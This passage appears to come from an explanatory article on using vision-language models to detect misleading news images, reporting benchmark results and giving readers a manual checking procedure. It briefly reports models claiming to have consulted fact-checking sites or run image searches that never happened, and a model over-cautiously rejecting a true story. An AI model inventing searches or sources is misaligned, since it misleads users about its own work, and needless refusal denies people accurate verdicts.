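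Giving the simulated users different profiles may not make their views very different, because Qwen2-VL-7B played all of them. They can share its weaknesses, such as reading signs that aren't there. On average, 9.5 of the 20 users were right, which is about what random guessing would achieve in a dataset with roughly equal numbers of true and false posts.

The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 9,773 posts and tested it on MFC-Bench, which covers several types of misinformation. The next table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after this training, with a general prompt and with a prompt that names the type of problem to look for.

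| Model and prompt | Manipulated content | Out-of-context images | Claims checked against images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, general prompt | 57.4 | 63.8 | 48.9 | 57.2 |
| Trained, general prompt | 65.8 | 74.6 | 80.8 | 67.2 |
| Untrained, specific prompt | 59.9 | 80.1 | 85.7 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o, specific prompt | 65.7 | 84.8 | 80.1 | 67.7 |

Training helped considerably when the prompt was general. But for out-of-context images, asking the untrained model whether the claim matched the image worked better than training it and asking a general question. A person checking a post doesn't always know which problem to ask about, though asking several specific questions takes little effort. A match also wouldn't show whether the flood post is true, since its caption fits the picture well.

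Some of the trained model's explanations are poor even when the verdict is right. One post pairs a waterfront photograph with a claim about a church's plans for a sports complex near Dallas. The model correctly labels the post false, but it cites a lighthouse in the background as a sign of image manipulation. The benchmark classifies the post as out of context, so probably only the pairing was wrong. In another explanation, the model writes that fact-checking websites have highlighted a tweet's falsehoods, although it answers in a single pass without looking anything up.

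The model can also be too cautious. It rejected a true story about a football administrator because the photograph didn't prove who the man was. Reflective tuning had a similar drawback, since models that resisted users' mistakes also became less likely to accept valid corrections. A model that requires visual proof of every name would reject many genuine news photographs.

The study's two benchmarks, MFC-Bench and MMFakeBench, group posts by the kind of falsehood rather than by date, so the reported gains don't show how well the model judges events that happened after its training. Once trained, the method takes about 0.16 seconds per post, compared with 1.08 seconds for a system that queries a model nearly six times. But generating the training data took about 83.5 hours of GPU time.

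### Checking the reasons and finding evidence

Another approach is to check a model's reasons before relying on them. Chen and colleagues use Qwen2-VL-72B to generate rationales from several perspectives and filter out bad ones before the final verdict. Cui and colleagues apply a related idea to training. They validated the rationales in a set of reasoning examples, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on those examples. They report that this gave the best results so far on detecting fake-news videos.

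Cross-checking works best when the rationales make different mistakes. Suppose a model invents a street sign in 20% of its rationales. If three rationales were independent, the chance that all three include the sign would be under 1%. If they all start from the same faulty description of the image, that chance could be as high as 20%, and their agreement would make the sign look more credible. Checking each detail against the image is safer than checking whether the rationales agree.

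Better checks for inconsistency have a similar limit, because the flood post contains no visible conflict. *CORE*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, trains models to find conflicts in a post and reports a 14.1% gain in accuracy over earlier systems on MMFakeBench.

Only outside evidence can establish when the flood photograph was taken. *FactGuard* (2026) describes a system for judging videos that learns when to look for such evidence. Its training examples show a model analysing a post, deciding whether it needs a search, reading the result and revising its reasoning. Fine-tuning then makes the whole sequence more likely:

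$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau \mid n)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the post and $\tau$ is the sequence of reasoning, searches, results and verdict.

The formula as written includes the search results in the sequence that the model learns to produce. If the training code does the same, the model could learn to invent plausible search results, much as Copilot cited image searches that never happened. Developers can avoid this by leaving the retrieved text out of the loss.

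Retrieval also has to find the right evidence, which seemed to be much of the difficulty in the Stanford study of text claims.

### What can a person checking a news image do?

A reader can use part of this without training a model. Before showing a model the flood post, they can crop out the caption, upload only the photograph, and ask for a description that includes any legible text and anything that would identify the place or date. A good answer states that the photograph shows no legible sign or date.

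Next, the reader can give the model the caption and ask which of its claims the description supports, contradicts or leaves open. The description supports the claim of a flood, but the town and the date should stay open. If the model cites a street sign it did not mention before, the reader can zoom in and look for it. This is a manual version of the two-step procedure for false captions, and it works better on sharp photographs than on blurred video frames.

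An open question such as "When was this taken, and what is the evidence?" gives the model less to agree with than "This is from this week, right?" Asking in a separate conversation whether the image is from an older date is a useful check.

The photograph's origin needs a separate check, preferably by the reader. A reverse image search may find older copies. The reader should open the pages, compare fixed details such as the bakery's front, and look for the earliest copy with a named photographer or publisher. A chatbot can suggest where to look, but its statement that it has run a search is no substitute for a page the reader can open.

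If a search finds that a newspaper published the same photograph several years ago, the claim that it shows this week's flood is false, however convincing the model's description sounds. If the search finds no earlier copy, the date is still unknown, because some old photographs, like many genuine ones, were not online before this week.
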